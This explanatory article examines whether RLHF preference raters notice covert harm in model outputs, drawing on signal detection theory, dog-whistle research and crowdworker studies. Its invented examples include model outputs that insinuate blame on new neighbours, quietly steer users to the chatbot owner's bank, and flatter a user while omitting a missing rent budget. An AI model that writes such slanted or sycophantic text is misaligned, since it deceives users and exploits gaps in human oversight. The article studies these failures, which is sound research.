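# Can Human Preference Raters Notice Covert Harm in Model Outputs?

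## What does a preference rater do, and what is covert harm?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and it reproduces whatever that text contained, including abuse and prejudice. In RLHF, which comes afterwards, people called preference raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) compare answers. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Some raters are crowdworkers, who find work through online task platforms, and others are full-time staff. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that ChatGPT also occasionally shows ordinary users two answers and asks which they prefer.

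Most model providers still rely heavily on the method and disclose little about how they run it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts preference judgments and rubrics (written lists of criteria for scoring an answer) as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer. A program usually can't check whether an answer hides a slur or a sales pitch, so a lot depends on what the raters notice.

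### One rating task

Suppose a user asks a model for the opening paragraph of a neighbourhood newsletter article about car break-ins. The rater sees this prompt and two outputs side by side, without knowing which model wrote each. Output A reports that break-ins have doubled since the spring and advises people to lock their cars. Output B gives the same figure and advice in livelier prose, and adds that the trouble began "around the time the new families moved into the Mill Road flats". The rater picks the one they think is better and moves on to the next pair.

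Written instructions guide raters' choices. The best-known public set comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It asks for outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless. A harmless output treats people with respect, does not denigrate members of particular groups and gives no bad real-world advice. When the three criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. But outside high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, raters should prefer an output that is much more helpful even if it is slightly less truthful or harmless. In borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAI wrote these instructions for its final evaluations. When raters were producing the training data, OpenAI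 told them to put helpfulness first.

Raters give their answers in different forms in different projects. Some projects offer an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often reduce the answer to a plain A or B before training on it. The 16 raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had to choose one of two research reports and give their main reason in one to three sentences. The researchers set no weights for the four criteria because they wanted to capture how people trade them off. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters first highlighted passages they liked and disliked, then ranked the pair, with instructions to declare a tie only in exceptional cases. Whatever the format,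 a win means only that the rater preferred one output to the other, and both may be harmful.

Developers then use these choices to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts the model until outputs that raters preferred tend to score above the ones they rejected, and the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. The language model then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No rater needs to read these answers. If raters regularly preferred paragraphs like output B, the reward model could learn to give higher scores to this sort of local colour, and the language model would start adding it for people who never asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the same pipeline with an extra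 step for outputs that several raters have judged. The developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority rule, before the reward model learns from them. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the reward model but train on the same kind of choices.

### What makes a harm covert

Covert harm is harm that a text does through implication, coded wording, slant or a hidden aim, while its literal content looks acceptable. Four invented outputs give an idea of the range:

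- Asked why prices are rising, a model blames "cosmopolitan financiers who are loyal to no country". Many readers see a complaint about bankers. Readers who know the history of such phrases see a complaint about Jews.
- The newsletter paragraph above accuses nobody of anything, yet its readers may come away thinking that the new families steal.
- A user asks how to choose a savings account. Every statement in the answer is true, but it lists the drawbacks of every bank except one, and that bank runs the chatbot.
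- A user wants feedback on a plan to put a redundancy payment into a café. The answer praises the user's courage, tidies up the wording and never mentions that the budget has no line for rent.

The financiers are an example of a coded appeal, or dog whistle, which is wording that has an innocent meaning for most listeners and a second meaning, or effect, for some. Listeners who know the second meaning are the in-group, and everyone else is the out-group. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes codes that the in-group consciously understands from wording that affects people without their awareness. Neo-Nazis use "88" as a conscious code, because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet and "HH" stands for "Heil Hitler". A rater from the out-group is unlikely to notice such a code. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) observes that outsiders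 may not know a code exists, and that the form of the words alone does not determine their meaning. Wording that works without people's awareness is hard to notice for a different reason, which is that the rater may be one of the people it affects. Such a rater might prefer output B for a reason they would reject on reflection.

The savings advice and the café feedback contain no code. To see what is wrong with them, a rater has to know something about savings accounts or small businesses and notice that something is missing. Lambert says developers often don't think to include sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, in the criteria they give raters.

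Language models produce covert harm even when nobody asks for it. In *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) had eight models continue a total of 1,920 conversations between two coworkers about a job applicant, and found covert harms throughout the output of seven models. One character remarks that "our team is mostly White, and he might have trouble communicating with them". The remark contains no slur, and standard toxicity detectors struggled with the conversations. The models, from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, are long out of date, but the remark is a good example of covert harm.

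Rating forms tend to suit more obvious harms. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI at first asked its InstructGPT raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. OpenAI replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Read literally, the newsletter paragraph does neither.

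### Four ways a harm goes unrecorded

If a rater chooses output B, the dataset records "B preferred", and that entry would look the same after any of four different events.

The rater may have missed the insinuation and taken the remark about new families as a way of indicating the date. Or the rater may have noticed it and not minded, because they also suspect the new families. A rater might also notice it, dislike it, and still choose B because B is much better written, which is roughly what an instruction to put helpfulness first requires. Or perhaps one rater objected and chose A, but two colleagues chose B, and the majority verdict went into the data.

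These cases need different remedies. Teaching raters how insinuation works would help a rater who missed it, but not one who agreed with it. If a rater weighed the harm and found it too small to matter, the developer would have to change the instructions or ask about harm separately from quality. Training would not help a rater who judged correctly but was outvoted.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) draws part of this distinction by separating raters with harmful opinions from raters who lack the time, information or skill to judge, or who are misled by the output. But researchers can rarely tell from ratings alone which kind of rater gave them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black content as toxic. They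 may have missed the insult, or noticed it and not cared. To find out, a researcher has to ask a separate question, such as what the text implies about the people it mentions, before asking whether that is acceptable.

A dissenting rater is probably often outvoted. The InstructGPT raters had passed a screening test that included spotting sensitive content, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) criticizes the practice of settling such disagreements by a vote among a few annotators while nobody studies their causes. Assigning each pair to a single rater doesn't help much, because the dissenter's choices are then a small minority of the training data.

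Some labels also express no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people asked for a rating will give one whether or not they have an opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So a majority that seems to have missed or tolerated a harm may consist partly of raters who had no opinion about it.

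### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A researcher can measure noticing directly by asking raters to flag the harmful outputs in a set that contains both harmful and harmless ones. A rater's hit rate is the share of harmful outputs they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs they flag. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a rater who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

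Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, offers a way to combine the two. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who label social media posts. The labeler gathers evidence for and against the view that a post breaks the rules, and reports the post once the evidence passes a threshold. Two labelers can therefore differ in how well they tell bad posts from good ones, which is their sensitivity, or merely in where they set the threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is

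d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the rater is guessing. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers nudge those values inwards. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which uses the measure for people spotting hazards in images, replaces them with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

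A rater with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has z-values of 0.52 and −0.52, so d′ is about 1.05. A second rater has 85% hits and 52% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.04 − 0.05, or about 0.99. The second rater misses half as many harmful outputs but also flags more than half of the harmless ones, and discriminates no better than the first. If a training course turned the first rater into the second, its organisers could truthfully report a 15-point gain in the hit rate, even though the course had only made the rater more willing to flag outputs.

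When harm is rare, a more suspicious rater raises more false alarms for each extra harm caught. In 1,000 outputs of which 50 are harmful, the first rater catches 35 and wrongly flags 285. The second catches 42 or 43 and wrongly flags 494, which is about 28 extra false alarms for each extra harm caught. False alarms can harm the people whose writing is flagged. *Annotators with Attitudes* cites earlier findings that toxicity detection wrongly flags text in African American English.

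Preference raters mostly choose between outputs rather than flag harmful ones, but d′ applies to choices too. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a rater with a d′ of 1.05 who is asked to pick the less harmful of two outputs, one harmful and one harmless but otherwise alike, will be right about 77% of the time. Real pairs always differ in other ways, so a rater who is asked which output is better may notice the harm and still pick the harmful one. Such a choice is therefore poor evidence that the rater missed the harm.

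### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Calculating any of these figures requires an answer key that marks which outputs are harmful, and such a key is difficult to make for covert harm. It could be based on what the speaker intended, how the text affects its readers, or what informed judges agree on, and these three standards often give different results.

Political disputes over coded language are usually about what the speaker intended. When the US politician Paul Ryan talked about the "inner city", a critic called the phrase code for "black", and Ryan replied that his remarks had nothing to do with race. The Philosophers' Magazine notes that he could say so without contradicting himself, whether or not anyone believed him. Outsiders are also bad at guessing intentions. Saul describes a London mural of hook-nosed bankers, whose artist Jeremy Corbyn supported before he became leader of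 the Labour Party. She found the antisemitism so obvious that she thought Corbyn must have seen it. Then she learned that very many of her friends in Britain had not, and she was no longer sure.

Harm may not require intent. Quaranto argues in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* that coded speech depends on a community having two practices for using the same expression, one that every competent speaker shares and another that only some people know. Anyone who uses the expression in the right setting can send the coded message. People do this when they naively repeat a talking point, and survey interviewers have done it by reading out a question about "inner city criminals" without knowing what the study was measuring.

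This account suits language models well because it is unclear whether a model intends anything. OpenAI's researchers said they could not infer InstructGPT's beliefs. A model can pick up a coded phrase from its training text and repeat it without any aim. Intention is harder to leave out of the savings example, where the aim is the bank's, because without that aim the answer would be merely incomplete.

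Researchers can measure effects on readers, but these effects differ from reader to reader. The newsletter paragraph may have no effect on somebody who likes the new neighbours, and a code that reaches one reader in fifty will hardly change the average effect.

Readers also find codes that are not there. An "88" on a sweatshirt may be a graduation year. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan started a prank campaign to link the "OK" hand gesture to white power, and most people who took offence at the gesture then were falling for a joke. Some white supremacists later adopted it in earnest. WHYY's *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* quotes Oren Segal of the Anti-Defamation League as saying that most people who make the gesture still just mean "OK". The correct label for a photograph of the gesture therefore depends on who is in it and when they posed. Tillyris (2023),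 in *Dog whistling and democracy*, goes further and criticises the "conceptual poverty and vacuity" of many accusations of dog-whistling.

The remaining option is to use informed judges, which is often the only practical choice for text from a model. Dammu and colleagues built their answer key by having three experts rate 100 conversations. The raters' expertise came from their collective experience of living within the Indian caste system and the American race system. Their agreement was respectable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.717, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All three gave the same rating 63.3% of the time, and at least two did so 94% of the time. The majority rating was used as the correct answer, and the three raters discussed the remaining cases. Judged against this shared key, individual experts missed a fair number of harms or saw harms that were not there,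 and it would be unreasonable to expect a crowdworker to do much better.

Coyne notes that the right answer depends on what a rater's label is for. If raters stand in for the developer, the right answer is whatever the developer would have said. If they supply evidence, it is a fact about the text or about what the community thinks of it. But a developer might also treat raters as representatives of the public, with some authority to decide how the system should behave. In that case, a rater who knowingly passes the newsletter paragraph has cast a vote, not made an error, so a hit rate would not measure the rater's accuracy. A rater who passes it without grasping what it insinuates is different, because other people will read the text quite differently from the way the rater did when voting.

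## Which audiences perceive coded political appeals?

Political scientists were studying who recognizes coded appeals long before anyone paid people to rate chatbots. In a typical experiment, they write several versions of a speech or policy statement, put a coded appeal in one of them, and compare how different groups of voters react. The voters aren't preference raters, and most of the texts are about American politics, but a speech that means different things to different listeners raises much the same problem as the newsletter paragraph about the Mill Road flats.

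Jennifer Saul distinguishes conscious codes from wording that works without people's awareness, and the two lead to different predictions. If a phrase is a conscious code, in-group members should be able to explain it and everyone else should be unable to. If the wording works without awareness, perhaps nobody can explain it, but it should still shift the opinions of people who see nothing odd in the text.

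Saul's main example of influence without awareness is a set of television adverts from the 1988 US presidential campaign. Supporters of George H. W. Bush attacked his opponent over Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed a rape while on weekend leave from a Massachusetts prison. The best-known advert showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that white voters' racial resentment became more closely tied to support for Bush while the Horton story was running, and that the link weakened after Jesse Jackson publicly called the campaign racist. Saul thinks the adverts worked only as long as viewers didn't notice that race was involved.

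Ian Haney-López, who wrote *Dog Whistle Politics*, argues in Demos' *How Trump Both Stokes and Obscures His Supporters' Racial Resentment* that coded appeals hide their racial content from the target audience itself, so that people can deny, even to themselves, that race agitates them. If he is right, someone who tells a researcher they noticed nothing may have been unaffected by the wording, or may have been influenced by it without recognizing its racial content.

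### A line from a hymn

The best-known experiment on a conscious code used a harmless religious phrase. In the 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness and idealism. Most listeners heard a slightly flowery compliment, but many evangelical Christians would have recognised a line from "There is Power in the Blood", a hymn about the blood of Jesus.

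Bethany Albertson, a political scientist, published a test of the phrase "wonder-working power" in 2015. Participants watched a video of a fictional candidate for Congress, Mike Reynolds, giving a short speech adapted from Bush's. Reynolds praised Americans who visit prisoners, shelter battered women and keep lonely old people company. Only the last sentence varied. One group heard "wonder-working power", a second heard an obviously religious appeal, and a third heard no religious appeal. Albertson removed the word "faith", which Bush had used in the same passage, so that the third version would contain no religious language.

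The in-group was Pentecostals. To check that they were likely to know the hymn, Albertson called ten Pentecostal churches on the pretext of a school project about hymns. Five agreed to take part, and all five knew the hymn. A survey company then showed the video to Pentecostals in May 2006. After Albertson removed 80 people the company had mistakenly drawn from its national panel, 402 remained. The out-group came from a separate general sample of 783 people.

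Albertson measured familiarity by asking people whether they had heard the phrase before and, if so, where. Nearly all of those who had heard it named church or a hymn, and nobody mentioned Bush. The main analysis of the Pentecostals leaves out those who did not know the phrase. For the general sample Albertson concentrated on people who did not understand its religious meaning, and the more detailed models cover 630 people. Both groups rated the candidate on five-point scales:

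| Group and question | Coded appeal | Obvious appeal | No religious appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals, first impression | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Pentecostals, likelihood of voting for him | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| General sample, first impression | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
| General sample, likelihood of voting for him | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

Pentecostals liked the candidate better when he used either kind of religious language, especially the coded hymn line, which raised their first impression of him by almost half a point. In the general sample, the obvious appeal lowered his rating by 0.22 points and the coded one by only 0.05. The negative reaction came mainly from people who thought there was too much religion in politics, an opinion that fewer than 3% of the Pentecostals held. These people would presumably have objected to the hymn as well if they had recognised it, so their mild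 reaction suggests that they did not.

This evidence is indirect and has some weaknesses. Outsiders were slightly less willing to vote for the candidate after hearing the coded line than after hearing no religious appeal (3.21 against 3.35). A few of them may have sensed a religious tone, but the overall test compares all three versions at once, so it doesn't show whether this gap is due to chance. Among the Pentecostals, when Albertson put back the people who didn't know the phrase, the effect on first impressions survived but the effect on voting was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14). A code should work less well on people who don't know it, but Pentecostals who know the phrase may also be more devout and respond more warmly to religious language in general.

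Neither group gave ratings that would alert anyone to a hidden meaning. People who understood the phrase liked it, and those who didn't gave roughly the score they would have given anyway. If the phrase had been code for hatred of a minority and had drawn the same reactions, a developer who looked only at average scores would have seen that the sentence was mildly popular.

### Rewriting a sentence

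A more direct way to find out what people think a word means is to ask them to replace it. Elina Lindgren and colleagues did this in a survey in February and March 2021 for *Coded Appeals and Political Gains* (2024), their study of the electoral effects of dog whistles. They took twelve suspected dog whistles from political messages in the Swedish media, put each one into a sentence, and asked respondents to replace the suspicious word with one or more words of their own.

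*Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT* (Hertzberg, Sayeed and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its word-replacement task with the sentence "The Swedish unions are controlled by globalists". One person might replace "globalists" with its literal meaning, "people concerned with international affairs". Another might write "communists" or an antisemitic slur. The researchers sorted the replacements into coded meanings, literal meanings and answers that fitted neither. The method's advantage is that the replacements show how participants understood the sentence without requiring them to say whether it is racist, or even to know what a dog whistle is.

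The coded meanings were mostly about immigrants. *Can political dogwhistles be predicted by distributional methods* (Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues, 2024) describes "suburban gang" as code for a gang of immigrants, similar to how "inner city" is used in the United States. "Remigration" sounds like a voluntary return to one's home country, but people who know the code take it to mean deportation. "Enrich" began as a sarcastic reply to claims that immigration enriches Sweden, and the in-group uses it to mean crime and destruction by immigrants.

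Hertzberg and colleagues give figures for five of the expressions. The last column shows how closely the people sorting the replacements agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, in two rounds of checks.

| Expression | Distinct replacements | With the coded meaning | Share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remigration | 776 | 268 | 35% | 0.74, 0.55 |
| Refugee policy | 801 | 216 | 27% | 0.73, 0.87 |
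| Suburban gang | 816 | 172 | 21% | 1, 1 |
| Help on location | 788 | 108 | 14% | 1, 0.82 |
| Enrich | 813 | 102 | 13% | 0.79, 0.91 |

For every expression, only a minority of responses gave the coded meaning. Hertzberg and colleagues count unique responses, so these figures are not quite shares of people. If fifty respondents all wrote "deportation" and the researchers counted it once, the real share would be higher than the table suggests. Popular literal replacements would have the opposite effect. The researchers also don't split the figures by party, age or background, so the survey gives an idea of how many readers understood a code without showing which ones.

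Descriptions of the survey also differ on how many people took part and what they were told to do. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) report that 900 of 1,780 people completed the task, a participation rate of 51%. Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues give the same rate but 1,045 people, which doesn't add up, so 900 is probably right. Hertzberg and colleagues write that respondents had to say what the word "really" meant, while both papers led by Boholm mention only an instruction to preserve the meaning of the sentence. Asking what a word really means encourages people to look for a hidden message. If that was the instruction, ordinary readers who haven't been prompted to look for one would probably find the coded meaning less often.

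A coded replacement can also come from a reader who hasn't detected any code. A respondent who turns "suburban gang" into "immigrant gang" may have recognized the politician's wording as coded, or may simply think of suburban gangs as immigrant gangs. Both people understood the insinuation in some sense, but only the first is likely to object to it. The survey also has no equivalent of a false-alarm rate, because all its sentences contained suspected dog whistles. To calculate one, the researchers would have needed sentences that used words such as "enrich" in their ordinary sense.

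### Influence without recognition

Most experiments on racial appeals test whether wording changes the relation between two sets of answers, such as those about racial stereotypes and those about policy, rather than asking people what the words mean. In a 2005 survey experiment, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked white Americans whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on programmes to prevent crime. For half of them, the question described the criminals as "inner city". Respondents' racial stereotypes were much more strongly related to their answers when the question included those two words. The wording had apparently brought racial attitudes into a question that didn't mention race, but the experiment can't show whether respondents were aware of this.

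In 2019, Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer tested the same idea in two experiments with a total of 1,797 white Americans. They measured participants' racial resentment two weeks in advance so that the questions about race wouldn't affect how people read the messages. Racial resentment is a standard scale in American political science, on which people score high if they agree, for example, that Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they only tried harder. Participants then read a political message, about welfare in one experiment and gun control in the other, in which a racial stereotype was implicit, explicit or absent.

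The theory of dog whistles predicts that implicit appeals will strengthen the influence of racial resentment on people's opinions, and that explicit ones will not, because openly racist statements put people off (Brown University, 2019). Wetts and Willer found that implicit appeals could have this effect, but in a group they had not expected. Wetts explains in Talking Points Memo that the messages worked best on white liberals with above-average racial resentment.

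Nobody predicted this result, so it deserves some caution. Dividing participants by ideology as well as by resentment gives researchers more chances to find an effect somewhere. But the same group stood out in both experiments. A fairly simple explanation is that resentful conservatives already opposed welfare and gun control, so a message against those policies had little left to change. If so, the results show that an appeal moves people who have the relevant prejudice but haven't yet formed opinions to match it, not that liberals are especially easy to influence.

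Wetts and Willer also have some evidence on recognition that complicates Saul's account. Resentful white liberals sometimes responded to the explicit appeals too, even though readers recognised those appeals as racially insensitive, so recognising an appeal doesn't always stop it from influencing people.

Other researchers have doubted whether implicit wording adds anything. In 2006, Gregory Huber and John Lapinski reported survey experiments with more than 6,000 people in which implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at bringing out racial resentment. Mendelberg disputed their interpretation. In 2018, Nicholas Valentino, Fabian Neuner and L. Matthew Vandenbroek argued that the norm against open hostility had weakened, so that many white Americans no longer rejected explicit appeals. A more recent survey experiment found that respondents readily identified racial content in an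 explicit message but not in an implicit one, as the theory predicts. But their racial attitudes seemed to shape their opinions even without a subtle cue. In that case, an experiment may find that a coded phrase has no effect because the prejudice it is supposed to activate already influences respondents' opinions.

Some coded appeals contain no coded phrase, so a glossary of coded expressions would be little help to a reader in detecting them. Bonikowski and Zhang, in *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, found that populist appeals, which attack elites, could activate hostility towards minorities. They also tested whether attacks on economic elites made people more hostile to countries that Americans often blame for the loss of manufacturing jobs, and found no comparable effect.

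### Hearing "white" in "Christian"

American politicians, including Donald Trump, often claim that Christians face persecution. The University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024) describes research on what people infer from such claims. The researchers suspected that white Christians also heard a promise to stand up for white people, and they tested this in four experiments with a total of 4,307 Christian adults.

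In the first two experiments, participants read about bias against Christians and then judged how much bias there was against white people. White Christians, but not Black Christians, saw more anti-white bias after the reading. In the third experiment, white Christians read about a politician who was worried about anti-Christian bias. Compared with a control group, they thought the politician cared more about anti-white bias and was more willing to fight for white people. They also found the politician less offensive than one who talked about anti-white bias openly.

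The participants in the fourth experiment were Black Christians. They too found talk of anti-Christian bias less offensive than talk of anti-white bias, but they didn't expect the politician to fight for Black people. They may have had some understanding of the signal, or just experience of politicians who talk this way. Either way, it hardly showed in their ratings of offensiveness, which is what a developer would most likely ask about.

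These experiments come closer to measuring recognition than an ordinary attitude study does, because participants had to say what the politician cared about. But participants could answer correctly without knowing that the message was coded. A white Christian might sense that "this person is on our side" without noticing that "our" had come to mean white. Of the studies described so far, only the Swedish survey asked readers directly what the words meant. Albertson asked whether people knew the phrase and inferred the rest from how much they liked the candidate. Wetts and Willer could tell whether readers found a message racially insensitive, but their main results, like those of Hurwitz and Peffley and of Bonikowski and Zhang, are about attitudes. The attitude studies therefore don't show what percentage of people "hear" dog whistles.

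### Why readers differ

The simplest reason is that some people have encountered the code before and others haven't. Albertson's Pentecostals knew the hymn from church. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues show how uneven exposure can be by comparing two Swedish forums: Flashback, where hostility to immigrants is common, and Familjeliv ("Family life"), which is mostly about parenting and everyday matters. Between 2010 and 2024, "globalist" appeared about 48 times per million words on Flashback and 2.5 times on Familjeliv. The figures for "enrich" were 29 and 8, and for "remigration" 18 and 4. These counts include literal uses, so someone who reads only Familjeliv may have had very few chances to learn the coded meanings.

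Codes also spread from one forum to another. For each quarter, the researchers used a language model to estimate how closely a word's contexts resembled the coded replacements from the Swedish survey. For "enrich" and "remigration", changes in this measure on Flashback helped predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, with no sign of influence in the other direction. The pattern was not reliable for "globalist". Boholm and colleagues suggest that people on Familjeliv may have avoided the word because they already associated it with antisemitism. The evidence is most solid for "enrich", because Familjeliv had so few examples of the other two words in some quarters that the researchers had to fill in missing values.

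An earlier analysis of Flashback from 2000 to 2022 found that words changed meaning fastest in years when the balance between their coded and literal meanings shifted. In the best-fitting version, this shift and the frequency of the word explained 81% of the variation. That figure overstates the support for the theory a little, because Boholm and colleagues computed both the speed of change and the shift in balance from the same representations of the words. Still, the findings from both forums make it unlikely that the share of people who know a code stays constant for long, so a phrase that hardly anyone understood in 2021 may be widely understood now.

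A phrase arguably stops being a dog whistle once everybody can hear its message. In *Trump's appeals to white anxiety are not 'dog whistles'*, Albertson (2020) criticizes press coverage of Trump on these grounds. Trump planned a rally in Tulsa, the site of a racist massacre, for Juneteenth, the holiday that marks the end of slavery. Newspapers called this a dog whistle, but Albertson argues that it was plain racism because everybody could hear it.

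But not everybody knows what happened in Tulsa. In 2013, Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter proposed that white Americans see less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about the racism of the past. They called this the Marley hypothesis, after a Bob Marley song about knowing your history. To test it, they gave a list of statements about historical racism, some describing real events and others invented, to white students from a midwestern university and Black students from two historically Black universities.

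The invented statements let Nelson and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate knowledge of history from a general readiness to believe the worst. The white students were worse at telling fact from fiction. They also perceived less racism, both in isolated incidents and in institutions, and the difference in knowledge statistically accounted for part of the gap in perception.

In 2019, Courtney Bonam and colleagues replicated the link between knowledge and perception and found further support for it in an experiment that taught people some history. The original study, though, is correlational. Students who choose a historically Black university differ from students at a midwestern one in many ways besides what they know about the past, and people who already see racism around them may read more about its history. Nelson and colleagues also had an answer key for the historical statements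 but not for present-day racism, so they could show that informed students perceived more of it, not that they perceived it more accurately. Their questions were about incidents and institutions, so applying the result to coded language is an extrapolation, though it seems reasonable to expect that somebody who knows the history of the phrase "cosmopolitan financiers" will be quicker to see what is wrong with it.

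Differences in knowledge don't fully explain who perceives a coded appeal. The white and Black Christians in the Washington experiments presumably both knew what "anti-Christian bias" meant, but they differed in whether "Christian" brought white people to mind. A white Christian who has spent a lifetime in white congregations might make this association without trying, while a Black Christian has good reason not to. Someone can therefore belong to the group a message names and still miss its second meaning.

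Motivation also affects what people perceive. In the study by Nelson and colleagues, white and Black students differed more over institutional racism if their racial identity was important to them. People may avoid seeing something that reflects badly on their own group, or look harder for something that threatens it. In 2019, Antoine Banks and Heather Hicks examined what happens when somebody points out the racial content of an implicit appeal. White people with liberal racial attitudes withdrew their support, but those with conservative racial attitudes did not. Explaining the code was enough to change the minds of people who objected to its message, while the rest either didn't accept the explanation or didn't mind the message.

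### From voters to paid raters

A developer who hires ordinary readers as raters will often get few who know a given code. If the Swedish figures are roughly right as shares of people, and a developer picked three Swedes at random to interpret the sentence with "enrich", the chance that at least two of them would see the coded meaning is about 4%. For "remigration" it is about 28%. A majority vote would therefore usually overrule a rater who noticed the coded meaning.

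Albertson's experiment gives reason not to assume that readers who understand a coded appeal will object to it. The people who understand a code best are often its intended audience. This is harmless when the code comes from a hymn, but a rater who knows the neo-Nazi slogan "88" may have learned it by campaigning against racism or by spending time on a forum where people use it approvingly. A developer who tested only raters' knowledge couldn't distinguish between the two.

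It is much less certain that coded wording changes the judgments of raters who don't notice it. The effects in the political experiments depend on the audience and the subject, and some researchers find that implicit wording makes no difference. These experiments also measured opinions about welfare or a candidate, rather than preferences between two newsletter paragraphs. A text could make readers slightly more hostile to immigrants without making them like the text any better.

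Raters also work under different conditions from voters. A voter who hears a speech usually knows who is speaking, and the speaker's party and past remarks are often the best clue that "suburban gang" has a coded meaning. A rater comparing two anonymous outputs has no such clue. Raters also have no favourite politician to defend, which may make them more willing to find fault. Many have written instructions to look for denigrating content, and some have time to look up an unfamiliar phrase. Most participants in the experiments had neither advantage, so their results may underestimate what a careful rater would notice. Researchers have since tested crowdworkers on dog whistles directly.

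Raters are probably worse at noticing coded appeals from another country's politics. Lindgren and colleagues surveyed Swedes about Swedish expressions, and even Albertson's out-group consisted of Americans listening to an American politician. A rater in Manila or Nairobi who judges English answers for users in Ohio may speak excellent English and still never have heard the hymn, the slogan or the local argument about suburbs. That rater is in the out-group for most American codes, just as an American would be for codes from Philippine or Kenyan politics.

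## Do crowdworkers and experts miss implied harm in text they label?

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) have come closest to directly testing whether crowdworkers notice coded language. They showed 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, to 62 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task platform. The workers judged whether each sentence they saw contained a dog whistle and, if so, picked the term and its meaning from lists of options. Over 720 judgments, they correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their accuracy was 49.0% for the term and 47.3% for the meaning.

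The last two figures are too generous, because a worker who correctly says that an ordinary sentence contains no dog whistle gets credit on all three questions. Kruk and colleagues don't report results for the coded sentences alone. But they do report F1, a score that combines how many coded sentences the workers caught with how often their flags were right. If the workers judged about as many coded sentences as ordinary ones, accuracy and F1 together are enough to work out the rest:

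| Question | Accuracy on all sentences | Correct on coded sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8% | about 61% |
| Which term is it? | 49.0% | about 26% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | about 22% |

The workers also flagged about 28% of the ordinary sentences, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.9, so they had some ability to tell coded sentences from ordinary ones. But in more than half of their hits they couldn't identify the right term, so they had sensed that something was wrong, suspected the wrong word, or guessed. Some of the correct terms must have been lucky guesses too, since each list had only seven options, including "not sure". The 22% who got the meaning right is close to the 21% of replacements that gave the coded meaning of "suburban gang" in the Swedish survey, although the methods were very different.

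The team prepared the answer key fairly carefully. Two members labelled each sentence separately, and the team kept only the sentences on which both agreed, dropping fewer than five. The coded terms came from a published glossary. Half of the ordinary sentences used a word from the same glossary innocently ("soy", for example, usually means a bean but can also mock liberal men as effeminate), so workers couldn't do well just by looking for suspicious words. A weakness is that glossaries go out of date. In a larger collection of examples, the team found people using "terrorist" as an insult for liberals, whereas the glossary lists it as code for Muslims. A worker who knew only the newer meaning would have been marked wrong.

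The way Kruk and colleagues vetted workers probably made the results look better. They judged the quality of each worker's answers by the ordinary sentences, on the reasoning that anybody who finds dog whistles in plain speech isn't paying attention. This removes careless workers, but it also removes very suspicious ones, and it lowers the false-alarm rate by design. The remaining workers were mostly white and included about as many liberals as conservatives. There were too few of them to show whether some groups did better than others. (All four of the language models that took the same test, from the GPT-4 generation, were more accurate than the workers.)

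### Raters who don't know what to look for

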